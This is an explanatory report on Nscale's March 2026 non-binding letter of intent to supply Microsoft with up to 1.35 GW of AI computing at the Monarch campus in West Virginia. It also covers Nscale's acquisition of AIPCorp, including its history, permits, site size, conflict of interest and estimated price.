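# Nscale's March 2026 letter of intent with Microsoft and its acquisition of AIPCorp: the Monarch AI campus in West Virginia

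## What was announced in March 2026, and who are the companies involved?

Nscale, a London company that rents out computers for artificial intelligence (AI), made two announcements on 16 March 2026 about Monarch, a data centre campus planned for Mason County, West Virginia. It made them at GTC, the chip designer NVIDIA's conference in San Jose, California. Nscale had signed a letter of intent to supply Microsoft with computing from the campus, and it had agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), which controlled the site. *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, published by the newsletter measuredai, describes the site as greenfield, meaning land without existing development.

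The letter of intent covers up to 1.35 gigawatts of AI computing. Nscale would build and run the data centres and fill them with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, racks that each join 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). Nscale (2026) promised delivery in several batches starting in late 2027 and named Caterpillar as the supplier of gas engines to power the site. The Norwegian investment company Aker, Nscale's largest outside shareholder, put the number of chips at about 430,000 in its stock-exchange notice *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026). A letter of intent records what two parties plan to agree, and it usually does not bind either of them to the main commercial terms.

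The purchase of AIPCorp went further than a letter of intent, because the two companies had signed a definitive agreement, which binds buyer and seller (AIPCorp, *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale*, 2026). Nscale would pay cash and its own shares for a site of up to 2,250 acres (about nine square kilometres), its development team, and a power system that West Virginia had certified as a microgrid, which lets it serve customers in its district outside ordinary utility regulation. In the acquisition release, Nscale (2026) forecast 2 gigawatts of power on the site by the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts in 2031. Nscale also set up a new division in Houston, Nscale Energy & Power, under AIPCorp's chief executive, Daniel Shapiro.

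Some accounts date the announcements to 17 March rather than 16 March, apparently because of time zones. At 21:23 Central European Time on 16 March, Aker filed a notice that referred to Nscale's announcements of that day. It was then afternoon in San Jose and New York, but already the morning of 17 March in Tokyo and Sydney. The European copy of the acquisition release from Nscale (2026) is dated 16 March, while the Japanese copy from Nscale (2026) and the copies on an Australian news agency's site are dated 17 March. The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026) appeared on 17 March but gives 16 March for the event. The Information had already reported the planned purchase on 12 March.

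### The companies

Nscale split off in 2024 from Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne, and its founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, once worked in coal mining, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. Cryptocurrency and AI computing companies both look for cheap electricity and fill buildings with processors that run day and night.

Investors have backed Nscale's change of business heavily. In September 2025 it raised $1.1 billion in a round that Aker led and NVIDIA joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). On 9 March 2026, a week before GTC, Nscale (2026) announced a further $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion and called it the largest Series C (roughly, a third major funding round) in European history. Aker and the American investor 8090 Industries led this round, and the other backers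 included NVIDIA, Dell, Lenovo, Nokia and Citadel. The $2 billion includes money raised earlier through a "SAFE", an arrangement in which investors pay first and receive their shares at a later round. Three directors joined the board at the same time: Sheryl Sandberg, a former chief operating officer of Meta; Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo; and Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom.

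It is harder to establish how much capacity Nscale was running at that point. In the Microsoft release it put its "current capacity" at over 1 gigawatt, but most of that must have been power it had secured or was still building out, not operational capacity as The Next Web reported. According to a Chinese newspaper report on the company's later share prospectus, 证券时报's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* (2026), Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs in use at the end of August 2026, out of 461,000 in use or under contract. A gigawatt spread over 25,000 chips would be 40 kilowatts each, while the Monarch figures imply about 3 kilowatts per chip (1.35 gigawatts divided by 430,000).

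The trade press calls companies like Nscale neoclouds, meaning that their main business is renting out large clusters of AI chips. CoreWeave and Nebius are better-known examples. The Information describes the model as borrowing to buy chips and then renting them to AI developers. A hyperscaler is one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which sell all kinds of computing to millions of customers. On size alone, "neocloud" fits Nscale better, but the company prefers "hyperscaler". It called itself a "Full Stack AI Hyperscaler" in the headline of the acquisition release, although Shapiro called the combined business a "neocloud platform" in the same release. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* (2026) uses "neocloud" for Nscale's existing business and treats "hyperscaler" as the company's own description of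 what it wants to become.

Microsoft is a prospective customer at Monarch. It builds its own data centres all over the world, and part of the reason it would rent from a start-up is probably that Nscale would have to finance the hardware. The measuredai newsletter estimates that servers for about a gigawatt would cost roughly $50 billion, which Nscale would pay first and hope to recover from Microsoft over several years. In Nscale's release, Microsoft executive Jon Tinter said only that the company's investments "blend owned datacenters, leased facilities, and strategic collaborations".

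Nscale had already announced an expanded deal in October 2025 to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs across Europe and the United States (Nscale, 2025). About 104,000 of those were for a Texas site of up to 240 megawatts. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) counts the Texas deal as the companies' fourth in two months, and Tech.eu's *Nscale snaps up major US data centre site* values it at up to $14 billion. Monarch would more than double the number of chips in that programme, at a single site. Microsoft might not have the campus to itself, because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took 460 megawatts there for six years, according to Kobie (2026) in *Reports*.

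AIPCorp, the seller's vehicle, was seven weeks old, having been created on 28 January 2026 according to The Information. Its sponsors were Fidelis New Energy, the energy developer that had worked on the site since 2021, and 8090 Industries, which co-led Nscale's March funding round. 8090 Industries therefore had an interest in both the buyer and the company being bought. Press reports usually describe AIPCorp as the owner of the site, but Aker wrote more precisely that it "holds rights to acquire" the land. Tech.eu, citing The Information, reported that Amazon and Meta had also shown interest.

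NVIDIA makes the chips Nscale buys, owns part of Nscale, and has signed up to rent computing from it. In 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would invest £500 million, according to National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*, which cited the Financial Times. By the time of the prospectus, the sum had grown to about $3.1 billion, according to 证券时报, with $2.1 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $1 billion in shares. Nscale has not disclosed how large a stake this gives NVIDIA. Some of the money NVIDIA invests can come back to it as payment for chips, so its investment is weak evidence of what a disinterested investor would think of Nscale.

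Caterpillar, the American maker of engines and heavy machinery, would supply natural gas generator sets from its G3500 series. Each set is a single unit made up of an engine and the electrical generator it drives. The Information put the number of sets at roughly 1,000. By May, the plans showed three buildings and 984 engines, some of them diesel, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026).

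### What the gigawatts measure

A watt measures the rate at which something uses or produces electricity. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, or about what 800,000 average American homes draw. Data centre companies state the size of a project in these units because chips change with every generation, while the supply of electricity limits how many chips a site can run. However, the figure can refer to power at different points in the electricity supply, and the companies seldom say which.

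Compute capacity is the power available to the computers that a customer rents. The 1.35 gigawatts in the Microsoft letter is compute capacity. Site load is the power the whole campus draws, which is higher because cooling equipment uses electricity and transformers and cables lose some. Installed generation is the combined maximum output of all the generators on the site. On a campus without a grid connection, it has to exceed the site load because engines break down and need servicing, and no utility can supply the missing power.

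"1.35 GW campus" and "2 GW campus" could describe the same site, where 1.35 GW is the computers' maximum power draw and 2 GW is the engines' generating capacity. If cooling and losses add a fifth to the computers' draw (an illustrative assumption, not a figure from Nscale), the site needs 1.62 GW at full load. With 1,000 engines of 2 MW each, it would have 0.38 GW to spare, so 190 engines could be idle at any time without cutting power to the computers.

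The site might hold 8 gigawatts after several rounds of expansion, a total that includes the first 2 gigawatts. If the ratio of engine capacity to computing stayed the same, 8 gigawatts of engines would support about 5.4 gigawatts of computing, four times what the Microsoft letter covers.

Nscale and Aker described the 8-gigawatt figure differently on the same day. In the Microsoft release, Nscale gave it as a potential "total power draw", which would make it the site's load, while Aker called it "power generation". Generation is the more likely meaning, because in the acquisition release Nscale presented the 8 gigawatts as an expansion of the first 2, which are the output of the Caterpillar engines. Journalists have also confused generation with load. The Information reported that Nscale would have 2 gigawatts of computing power online by the first half of 2028, which overstates the computing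 by nearly half if the Microsoft letter accounts for all of the first phase.

### The promised dates

Nscale attached dates to three milestones in March 2026.

| Promised for | Milestone | Stated by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | First tranche of computing for Microsoft | Nscale, 16 March 2026 |
| First half of 2028 | 2 GW of gas-fired generation on the site | Nscale and Aker, 16 March 2026 |
| 2031 | About 8 GW of generation | Nscale and Aker, 16 March 2026 |

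The first computers are due before the first 2 gigawatts of power is complete. This is possible if the engines also arrive in stages and enough of them are running by late 2027 to power the first tranche. On 28 August, Sævold (2026), in *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*, still gave the end of 2027 for the start of operations. The date for the full 8 gigawatts is the least firm. Nscale wrote that it "expected" the first 2 gigawatts but had "planned" the 8, and Aker called the 2 gigawatts a "target" and the 8 an "ambition".

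## What did the letter of intent commit Microsoft and Nscale to?

The letter probably did not require Microsoft to rent anything at Monarch or require Nscale to reserve the capacity for Microsoft. The companies announced the letter but did not publish it, so outsiders know its terms mainly from Nscale's press release and Aker's stock-exchange notice.

### The published terms

The letter covers "up to" 1.35 gigawatts, which sets a maximum but no minimum. Nscale included "up to" in a bullet point at the top of its release but left it out of the headline and opening sentence. Some press reports also left it out, including BeBeez's *Nscale acquires 8GW Monarch Compute Campus, Microsoft signs on for 1.35GW* (2026).

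Nscale would deliver the computing in several batches from late 2027. It did not say how many, how large, or when the last one would arrive. Batches suit Nscale because it can start charging for the first computers while it builds the rest. They could also suit Microsoft if the final contract lets it cancel later batches when Nscale falls behind or demand drops. A batch could be fairly small, since measuredai notes that Nscale could bring the buildings' wings into service one at a time. The plans show three buildings with four wings each, and measuredai puts a wing's peak demand at about 150 megawatts.

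The hardware would be Vera Rubin systems "and future technologies", so later tranches could contain whatever NVIDIA sells after Rubin. This protects Microsoft from receiving an old design in 2029 or 2030. The figure of about 430,000 chips is provisional because it assumes Rubin throughout.

Nscale described the contract as an "initial" multi-year period of compute services, together with a long-term lease of the data centre.

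Nscale did not give a price or say how many years the services or the lease would last. It did not name any conditions for a final contract, such as permits, financing or the completion of the AIPCorp purchase. It also did not say whether the letter has an expiry date, or whether either company had promised not to negotiate with others in the meantime.

Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to a six-year deal worth $44.6 billion for 460 megawatts at the same campus, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026). At the same rate, 1.35 gigawatts would cost Microsoft about $131 billion over six years. This is only a rough estimate, because Microsoft might negotiate a different rate or want different equipment.

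### Compute services and leases

Under a compute services contract, Nscale would buy, install and run the chips and charge Microsoft for access. Large contracts of this kind usually reserve a fixed amount of capacity, which the customer pays for whether or not it uses it. Under a data centre lease, the landlord supplies a building with power and cooling, and the tenant typically brings its own computers. Microsoft already rents buildings this way. It signed 20-year "triple-net" leases at its Fairwater site in Atlanta, according to measuredai, under which the tenant pays the property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

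The table shows who usually bears each risk. Nscale and Microsoft could agree on something else for Monarch.

| Risk | Compute services | Data centre lease |
|---|---|---|
| Construction is late or over budget | Nscale, because Microsoft pays only once the computers work | Nscale until it hands over the building, then Microsoft for fitting it out |
| The chips fail or lose value quickly | Nscale | Microsoft |
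| Microsoft needs less than it reserved | Microsoft, until the term ends | Microsoft, until the lease ends |
| Microsoft leaves at the end and nobody replaces it | Nscale, with old chips and an empty building | Nscale, with an empty building |

Nscale's risk on the chips would depend on the length of the services term. If Microsoft's payments over that term cover the full cost of the chips and the interest on them, anything Nscale earns from the chips afterwards is extra profit. If they do not, Nscale would be relying on demand for Rubin chips in the 2030s, which is risky because measuredai puts the life of such chips at around four years. Buildings and power plants last for decades, which is probably why the companies paired a shorter contract for the computers with a longer one for the building.

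Nscale did not say who the tenant would be or when the lease would start. The most natural reading is that Microsoft would use Nscale's computers for some years and hold the building for longer. It could then renew the service, ask Nscale for newer chips or install its own. The word "initial" supports this reading because it implies a later period on other terms. Some tranches could also be services and others leases. The difference matters to Nscale because fifteen or twenty years of rent from Microsoft could support loans for the buildings and the gas plant, while a services contract of five or six years would mostly support loans for chips.

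### What a letter of intent binds

Nscale's release does not use the word "non-binding". The measuredai newsletter calls the letter non-binding, while BeBeez says more cautiously that letters of intent are "generally not legally binding". Both are probably right about the main deal, but few letters of intent have no legal force at all.

A typical letter of intent has a commercial part and a shorter legal part. The commercial part lists the quantity, dates and perhaps price that the companies expect to agree on, often with an explicit statement that these terms are not binding. The legal part is binding and usually requires both sides to keep the talks confidential. It may also settle who pays the lawyers and which country's law applies. Sometimes it includes an exclusivity clause, in which one or both sides promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period, often a few months.

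English and American courts treat the rest of such a letter somewhat differently. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, held that a bare agreement to negotiate is unenforceable, although a promise not to negotiate with others for a fixed time can be enforceable. Some American courts go further. In *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune* (1987), a federal court in New York recognised a kind of preliminary agreement that obliges both sides to negotiate the open terms in good faith, but not to reach a deal. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a company to claim the profits it had lost when the other side negotiated in bad faith, even though the term sheet the two sides were meant to follow was marked "non binding".

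Nscale is an English company and Microsoft an American one, and neither has said which law governs the letter. Under English law, Microsoft could probably leave the talks without giving a reason. Under New York or Delaware law, Microsoft would have to be more careful about how it left if the letter includes a promise to negotiate in good faith. A court would be unlikely to make Microsoft rent 1.35 gigawatts in either case.

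Before the letter could become a definitive agreement, Microsoft would have to check the site, the permits, the gas supply and Nscale's ability to pay for the chips. Lawyers would then write the full services contract and lease, including the price, the tests that each tranche must pass, the compensation for late delivery and each side's right to end the contract. A common arrangement is a master agreement with a separate order for each tranche, so that the customer commits to one tranche at a time. Even a signed agreement can depend on conditions, such as the supplier securing finance.

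Nscale's later figures also suggest that the letter was not a contract. In September 2026 the company filed an S-1, the registration statement the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing listed $103.4 billion of "active and contracted customer commitments" at the end of August, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft accounted for about $43.8 billion of that, in contracts running until 2033, 金融界 reported.

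The Monarch letter is very unlikely to be included in this total. The Information puts the cost of servers at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the servers for 1.35 gigawatts would cost Nscale at least $67 billion, more than all of Microsoft's contracts combined. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* also describes the letter as signed "separately".

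### Why Microsoft would rent

In Nscale's release, Microsoft's Jon Tinter gave only a general reason for mixing owned and rented data centres, which was to meet "near-term and long-term demand". Demand for AI computing can change a lot within a year or two, while a data centre takes years to build and lasts for decades. Renting lets Microsoft add capacity that it may not want to keep.

The measuredai newsletter gives more specific reasons. One is that Nscale would bring its own land, power plant and builders, so Microsoft could get a gigawatt without using its places in the queues for grid connections or delaying its own projects. Another is that Nscale would have to raise the capital, although Microsoft would pay for it in the end. Nscale almost certainly borrows at higher interest rates than Microsoft and needs a profit as well, so each hour of computing should cost Microsoft more over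 the long run than in its own data centre. In return, Microsoft gets the computers sooner and can leave when the term ends.

Another reason, according to measuredai, is carbon emissions. Companies report emissions from their own equipment as Scope 1, those from the energy they buy as Scope 2, and those of their suppliers and customers as Scope 3. The gas plant's permit would allow emissions about 77 times Microsoft's Scope 1 total for its 2024 financial year. If Nscale owns the plant and sells computing as a service, those emissions fall under Microsoft's Scope 3. They would still count towards Microsoft's pledge to become carbon negative, so the benefit is mostly presentational. It might also be temporary, because if Microsoft later leased the buildings and ran them itself, the electricity it bought from Nscale's plant would normally count as Scope 2.

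Microsoft already had contracts with Nscale in four countries, all for GB300 chips, the NVIDIA generation before Rubin. The chip counts and dates in the table come from the October release by Nscale (2025), and the values come from European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO*.

| Site | GB300 chips (approx.) | Promised start | Reported value |
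|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 | Not given | $6.2 billion |
| Texas | 104,000 | Third quarter of 2026 | Up to $14 billion, together with Sines |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | First quarter of 2026 | Included with Texas |
| Loughton, England | 23,000 | First quarter of 2027 | Not given |

The chips total about 192,000, which Nscale rounded to 200,000. The values without Loughton total $20.2 billion, and CNBC and the Financial Times put all four sites at up to $24 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025). Later totals are much higher. Some months after the Monarch announcement, measuredai put Microsoft's commitments to Nscale at around $46 billion excluding the letter of intent, close to the $43.8 billion in the S-1. The two companies presumably signed more contracts after October 2025, but it is unclear how many were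 in place by March 2026.

Nscale had delivered very little of this by the end of 2025, so Microsoft had good reason to sign something weaker than a contract. Microsoft provided about 73% of Nscale's revenue that year, 金融界 reported, but the accounts that Rijo reproduces show total revenue of only $33 million, which means Microsoft paid Nscale about $24 million. European Business Magazine also noted, in its report on the Texas deal, that Nscale had not yet completed a data centre on undeveloped land, which is what Monarch requires.

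Tinter's language was also weaker in March 2026. He called Monarch a "collaboration" and "an important step", whereas in October 2025 he had spoken of "our agreement" and called Nscale "an ideal partner".

The October release also shows that an announced right to future capacity can be uncertain. Nscale originally wrote in it that Microsoft had an option on a further 700 megawatts in Texas from late 2027, but withdrew that statement as incorrect on 5 November 2026. The same day, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026) relayed the news that Microsoft had declined the extra capacity. Microsoft had by then also left the British project, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

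### What each company gained

According to measuredai, the letter works as an option for Microsoft. If demand for AI holds up and Nscale builds on time, Microsoft can sign the full contract. If not, it can decline to sign, leaving Nscale and its financiers with the construction costs. Neither company has announced a deposit or a fee, so the option may have cost Microsoft little beyond legal fees. The option was also valuable because Microsoft had rivals for the site. Besides Amazon and Meta, the AI cloud company Fluidstack had reportedly looked at it.

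The letter is only loosely comparable to an option, though, because an option holder can make the seller sell at an agreed price. The non-binding letter gives Microsoft no such right, and unless there was an exclusivity clause, Nscale was also free to raise its price or find another customer. Five months later, it sold 460 megawatts of capacity at Monarch to Anthropic. According to measuredai, 1.35 gigawatts was all the computing capacity Nscale was offering in the first phase. If that is still so, at most 890 megawatts remain for Microsoft.

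Nscale may also have needed the letter to raise money. It let a company with $33 million of annual revenue present Microsoft as the expected main customer of a campus that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nscale was preparing to go public, and The Information reported that one of its backers, 8090 Industries, had told prospective investors this could happen by September. According to the same report, Goldman Sachs had prepared fundraising documents that forecast Nscale's revenue rising from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $30 billion in 2027, assuming the AIPCorp purchase went through. Monarch could contribute little to the 2027 figure because its first computers were due only late that year, but a customer like Microsoft makes any forecast of fast growth easier to believe. The owners of AIPCorp also had reason to welcome the letter, because they were taking part of their payment in Nscale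 shares. The Next Web reported that Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, presented the letter to Aker's own investors, in a stock exchange notice, as strengthening a relationship with Microsoft that already brought in revenue.

There is less evidence that Nscale needed the letter to order equipment. Before the Microsoft announcement, Caterpillar had already agreed to supply the engines for the first 2 gigawatts, according to BeBeez. Nscale had also announced its $2 billion funding round a week earlier, although the investors may well have known about the talks with Microsoft.

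The chips cost much more than the engines, and lenders usually want to see a signed customer contract before they finance them. Sometimes even a signed contract is not enough. When Nscale filed its S-1, it had signed agreements with Anthropic but no committed financing for them, according to Rijo. The Microsoft letter could help Nscale sell shares, but Nscale would almost certainly have needed the definitive agreement to borrow some $67 billion for servers.

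## What did Nscale acquire with AIPCorp?

Nscale acquired AIPCorp's rights to land, state certification and order for gas engines, and took on the staff who had arranged them. AIPCorp had no data centre or power plant. Much of what it had came from an earlier plan to make hydrogen on the site.

### From hydrogen to data centres

In August 2023, West Virginia's governor at the time, Jim Justice, announced Fidelis New Energy's plan for the Mountaineer GigaSystem at Point Pleasant. Fidelis would make hydrogen from natural gas, capture the resulting carbon dioxide, and store it underground. The plan had four phases at about $2 billion each, with the first unit starting up in 2028, according to the West Virginia Governor's Office's *Gov. Justice announces Fidelis New Energy to build hydrogen project* (2023). The state expected to earn over $100 million a year from storing about 10 million tonnes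 of carbon dioxide, or roughly $10 a tonne.

Data centres had a smaller part in this plan. The "Monarch Cloud Campus" would be one customer for the hydrogen, alongside greenhouses, transport and steelmaking. The campus might eventually reach 1,000 megawatts, for over $5 billion more. AI servers alone for that capacity now cost about ten times as much, so the estimate probably covered little more than the buildings.

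West Virginia's Economic Development Authority approved up to $62.5 million in forgivable loans for the project, according to The Dominion Post's *State officials announce hydrogen plant with big public investment*. A borrower does not have to repay such loans if it meets agreed conditions. Justice had urged the authority's members to approve the loans, according to The Inter-Mountain's *Officials approve delayed Mason County project* (2023). The Governor's Office said the state's incentive package would help pay for the geological studies that Fidelis needed for its storage permits. The state also planned to lease Fidelis the pores in the rock beneath public wildlife areas. Environmental groups objected to the use of public money and doubted that carbon capture would work.

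By February 2025 the data centres had become the main project. The next governor, Patrick Morrisey, announced that Fidelis would work with Babcock & Wilcox, a maker of boilers and power equipment, on a plant to supply a "Monarch AI Data Center System". The plant would turn coal into hydrogen, steam, electricity or synthetic gas, using 200 tons of coal a day at first and possibly 2,900 later, according to the West Virginia Press Association's *Governor Patrick Morrisey announces major economic development project in Mason County*. Fidelis still planned to make hydrogen from gas, but for local businesses. A state law passed that year let the site's power district use any fuel, and by January 2026 the developers had chosen gas engines for the first phase.

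Some later accounts mix up the two projects. In March 2026, CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject* described the GigaSystem as a district that "produces" carbon-free hydrogen for the data centres, although Fidelis had never promised any hydrogen before 2028.

Fidelis and 8090 Industries launched AIPCorp in January 2026 to own and run Monarch. CommercialSearch calls it a "joint venture", which fits better than The Information's description of it as the result of a merger between the two, because 8090 went on investing under its own name. In a statement from his office, Justice, by then a US senator, welcomed the launch as the result of his work in 2023.

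According to Caterpillar, AIPCorp was looking at other American sites where it could repeat the model. Yet its founders agreed to sell it within weeks. They may have wanted a company that was easy to sell, with Monarch separated from Fidelis's other projects, or they may have received a good offer. Shapiro explained the sale in Nscale's release by saying that AIPCorp had always wanted to combine power and computing, and that the sale achieved this "instantly".

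### What came with the company

Nscale bought AIPCorp itself rather than its individual assets, so AIPCorp's contracts, permits and debts would normally stay with AIPCorp under its new owner. This saves time because Nscale does not have to apply for the certification again or renegotiate the engine order, unless the other party has a right to object to a change of ownership. Nscale also takes on any liabilities.

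| Item | What AIPCorp had in March 2026 | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Rights to acquire up to 2,250 acres | Complete the land purchases |
| Power system | State certification as a microgrid | Build it |
| Engines | A purchase agreement for 2 GW | Take delivery and install them |
| Gas | Planned supply through several pipelines, including the 30-mile Prosperity Line | Get permits for the gas pipe |
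| Permits | Some existing permits | Apply for a construction permit |
| Staff | The AIPCorp and Fidelis teams | Move them to Nscale |

The engine order was probably one of the most valuable assets Nscale acquired. AIPCorp signed it with Caterpillar and Boyd CAT, the regional dealer, on the day of AIPCorp's launch. Deliveries would run from September 2026 to August 2027, according to Utility Contractor's *AIP Corp. Turns to Caterpillar for Power Solutions*. The Information reported that the usual equipment for a plant of this size has waiting lists of several years, so a buyer without an existing order in March 2026 would have struggled to match those dates. AIPCorp had forecast that all 2 gigawatts would be online in 2027, but Nscale moved this to the first half of 2028 when it announced the purchase.

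The permits were less complete than early reports suggested. Shortly before the sale, BeBeez carried a report that the site was said to have cleared the necessary regulatory obstacles. That may have been true of the microgrid certification, but Marcellus Drilling News reported that "the new owners" applied for a construction permit only on 20 April. In June it reported that the state was still reviewing permits for the gas pipe. The Energy Mag's *Nscale in Talks to Acquire 8GW West Virginia AI Data Center Site* (2026) made the more cautious claim that Nscale would gain the "existing permits and power agreements".

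The staff became Nscale Energy & Power, Shapiro's new division in Houston, with his AIPCorp co-founder Bengt Jarlsjo as his deputy. The two have worked together for more than 20 years, according to AIPCorp. Nscale wrote that the entire AIPCorp and Fidelis organisation would join, and that the AIPCorp team had "nearly a decade of experience and continuity in AI infrastructure development". The claim about experience is hard to reconcile with Fidelis's history, since Fidelis was presenting itself as a hydrogen and carbon storage developer in 2023 and had worked on Monarch only since 2021. The team clearly did have experience of West Virginia's politics, landowners and regulators, which Nscale would have needed years to build.

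Neither company's March release mentions the carbon storage rights or the state loans. They may have stayed with Fidelis New Energy, since Nscale announced that it was hiring Fidelis's people but not that it was buying Fidelis.

### How large is the site?

Published figures for the site range from 1,000 to 2,380 acres, probably mostly because some figures cover the whole project and others only its first part.

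In 2023 JPT, an oil industry journal, reported that the site of the hydrogen complex was 1,000 acres along the Ohio River. By 2025 the developers had added a second location. The 2,300 acres in Morrisey's announcement consisted of the Monarch Compute Campus at North Point Pleasant and an "Expansion" campus. Together, the two had more than 1,000 acres where data centres could be built.

| Acres | Where the figure appears | What it probably covers |
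|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JPT, 2023 | The original hydrogen site |
| 2,300 | West Virginia Press Association, 2025 | Both locations |
| Up to 2,250 | Nscale, March 2026 | All the land that AIPCorp had rights to acquire |
| 2,380 | Marcellus Drilling News, May 2026 | The whole project, by a slightly different count |
| About 1,100 | The air permit | The first campus only |

The three larger figures differ by less than 6%, which is unsurprising when a developer assembles a site from many parcels, because an owner may refuse to sell or a survey may correct a boundary. Nscale qualifies its figure with "up to", which allows for such changes.

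The air permit covers a particular plant and the land it stands on, so it need not include land for later phases. Its 1,100 acres are more likely the first campus, though they could also be the buildable area of both locations.

If 2 gigawatts needed all 1,100 acres, the full 2,250 acres would hold only about 4 gigawatts, half of what Nscale has planned. To reach 8 gigawatts, Nscale would have to leave much of the first campus free for later phases, build more densely or buy more land.

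### 8090 Industries on both sides

8090 Industries co-led Nscale's funding round and, a week later, was among the sellers of AIPCorp. This is legal and fairly common among venture investors, who often introduce the companies they own to each other. Nscale's other shareholders still have reason to ask how the companies set the price.

Suppose, for illustration, that 8090 owned half of AIPCorp and 5% of Nscale. If Nscale paid $100 million too much in cash, 8090 would gain $50 million as a seller and lose $5 million as an Nscale shareholder. Nscale's other shareholders would lose $95 million. An investor that owns shares in both companies gains when the buyer overpays if its share of the seller is larger than its share of the buyer.

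With payment in shares, the lower the parties value Nscale, the more shares the sellers receive for the same price. The obvious benchmark was the $14.6 billion valuation from the funding round that 8090 had just co-led.

Some evidence also suggests that the price was reasonable. Aker owned about a quarter of Nscale and had no known stake in AIPCorp, so it would have lost more than most from an inflated price. It told its investors that the purchase would dilute existing shareholders slightly but create "material value". The two sides had separate financial advisers, Morgan Stanley for Nscale and Greenhill for AIPCorp. Rijo reports that Morgan Stanley and Mizuho, Greenhill's parent, both later got roles in Nscale's planned share sale. However, large banks often work for both sides in this way.

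Nscale named 8090 as a lead investor in its funding release. In its acquisition release, it named 8090 as a sponsor of AIPCorp but did not mention that 8090 had also invested in Nscale. The Information made the connection in its report on the deal. In the March releases, Nscale did not disclose 8090's percentage stake in either company, whether Nscale's directors obtained an independent opinion on the price, or whether anyone linked to 8090 took part in the decision.

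Under American securities rules, a company that files an S-1 must describe any recent transaction above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a holder of more than 5% of its voting shares had a material interest. Whether the rule covers 8090 depends on the size of its stake and whether it has a representative on the board.

### The price and the closing date

Neither company announced a price in March, as EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia* noted. Aker's figures do allow an estimate of the part that Nscale paid in shares. Aker expected the purchase to reduce its stake from 23.9% to 22.7% on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts shares that Nscale has promised as well as those it has issued. For that to happen, Nscale would have to issue new shares equal to about 5.3% of the existing total:

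23.9 ÷ 22.7 ≈ 1.053

At the $14.6 billion valuation, those shares would be worth about $770 million. Because Aker rounded its percentages, the figure could range from about $700 million to $840 million. The estimate also assumes that the parties valued Nscale's shares at the March funding round price.

The $770 million, which excludes the cash, is about $340,000 for each of the 2,250 acres, while farmland in West Virginia usually costs a few thousand dollars an acre. AIPCorp did not own the land yet, so Nscale was paying almost entirely for the certification, the place in Caterpillar's queue, the gas arrangements and the team. The sum is still small next to the cost of the campus. At the low end of EnergyTech's range for data centre construction, $10 million per megawatt, 1.35 gigawatts would cost $13.5 billion to build.

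The total price is still unclear, as is whether any of it depends on milestones. Buyers often hold back part of the payment for a development site until it has its permits or first receives power. If Nscale promised the sellers further shares on such terms, Aker's fully diluted figure may already include them. The S-1 would be the place to find these terms, because a company's accounts normally break down the price of a large acquisition, including payments that depend on later events. Press coverage of the filing has focused on Nscale's losses and customer contracts.

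The purchase most likely closed between 27 March and 8 May 2026. Late on 27 March, Aker (2026) still described its completion as a future event. In its first-quarter results on 8 May, Aker (2026) put its stake at 22.8%, close to the level it had expected after the purchase. The reference to "new owners" in April also supports this timing. A lobbying registration filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives (2026) on 22 July lists Aker's stake as 22.68%.

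None of this is conclusive, because Aker could have counted the new shares before Nscale issued them. Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock* (2026) has a long list of Nscale news, running to November, that includes the March agreement but no notice that the purchase had closed. Nscale may have thought a second announcement unnecessary because it had already headlined its March release "Nscale Acquires".

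The sellers cannot easily sell their Nscale shares because Nscale is still private, and Rijo reports that Nscale expects almost all its shareholders to agree not to sell for 180 days after a listing. The sellers therefore still have a financial interest in how Monarch turns out.

### From energy to compute

AIPCorp called the combined business the world's first "vertically integrated energy-to-compute" hyperscaler. A vertically integrated company owns several successive stages of production. At Monarch, Nscale would own the power plant, the buildings and the computers, and sell the computing. It would still buy engines from Caterpillar, chips from NVIDIA, and gas from producers in the Marcellus Shale, a large gas-bearing rock formation.

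The claim to be first is doubtful. Crusoe, an American company founded in 2018, started by running computers on gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off at the well, and later became an AI cloud provider. The integration at Monarch was also still a plan in March 2026, since AIPCorp had not yet generated any electricity there.

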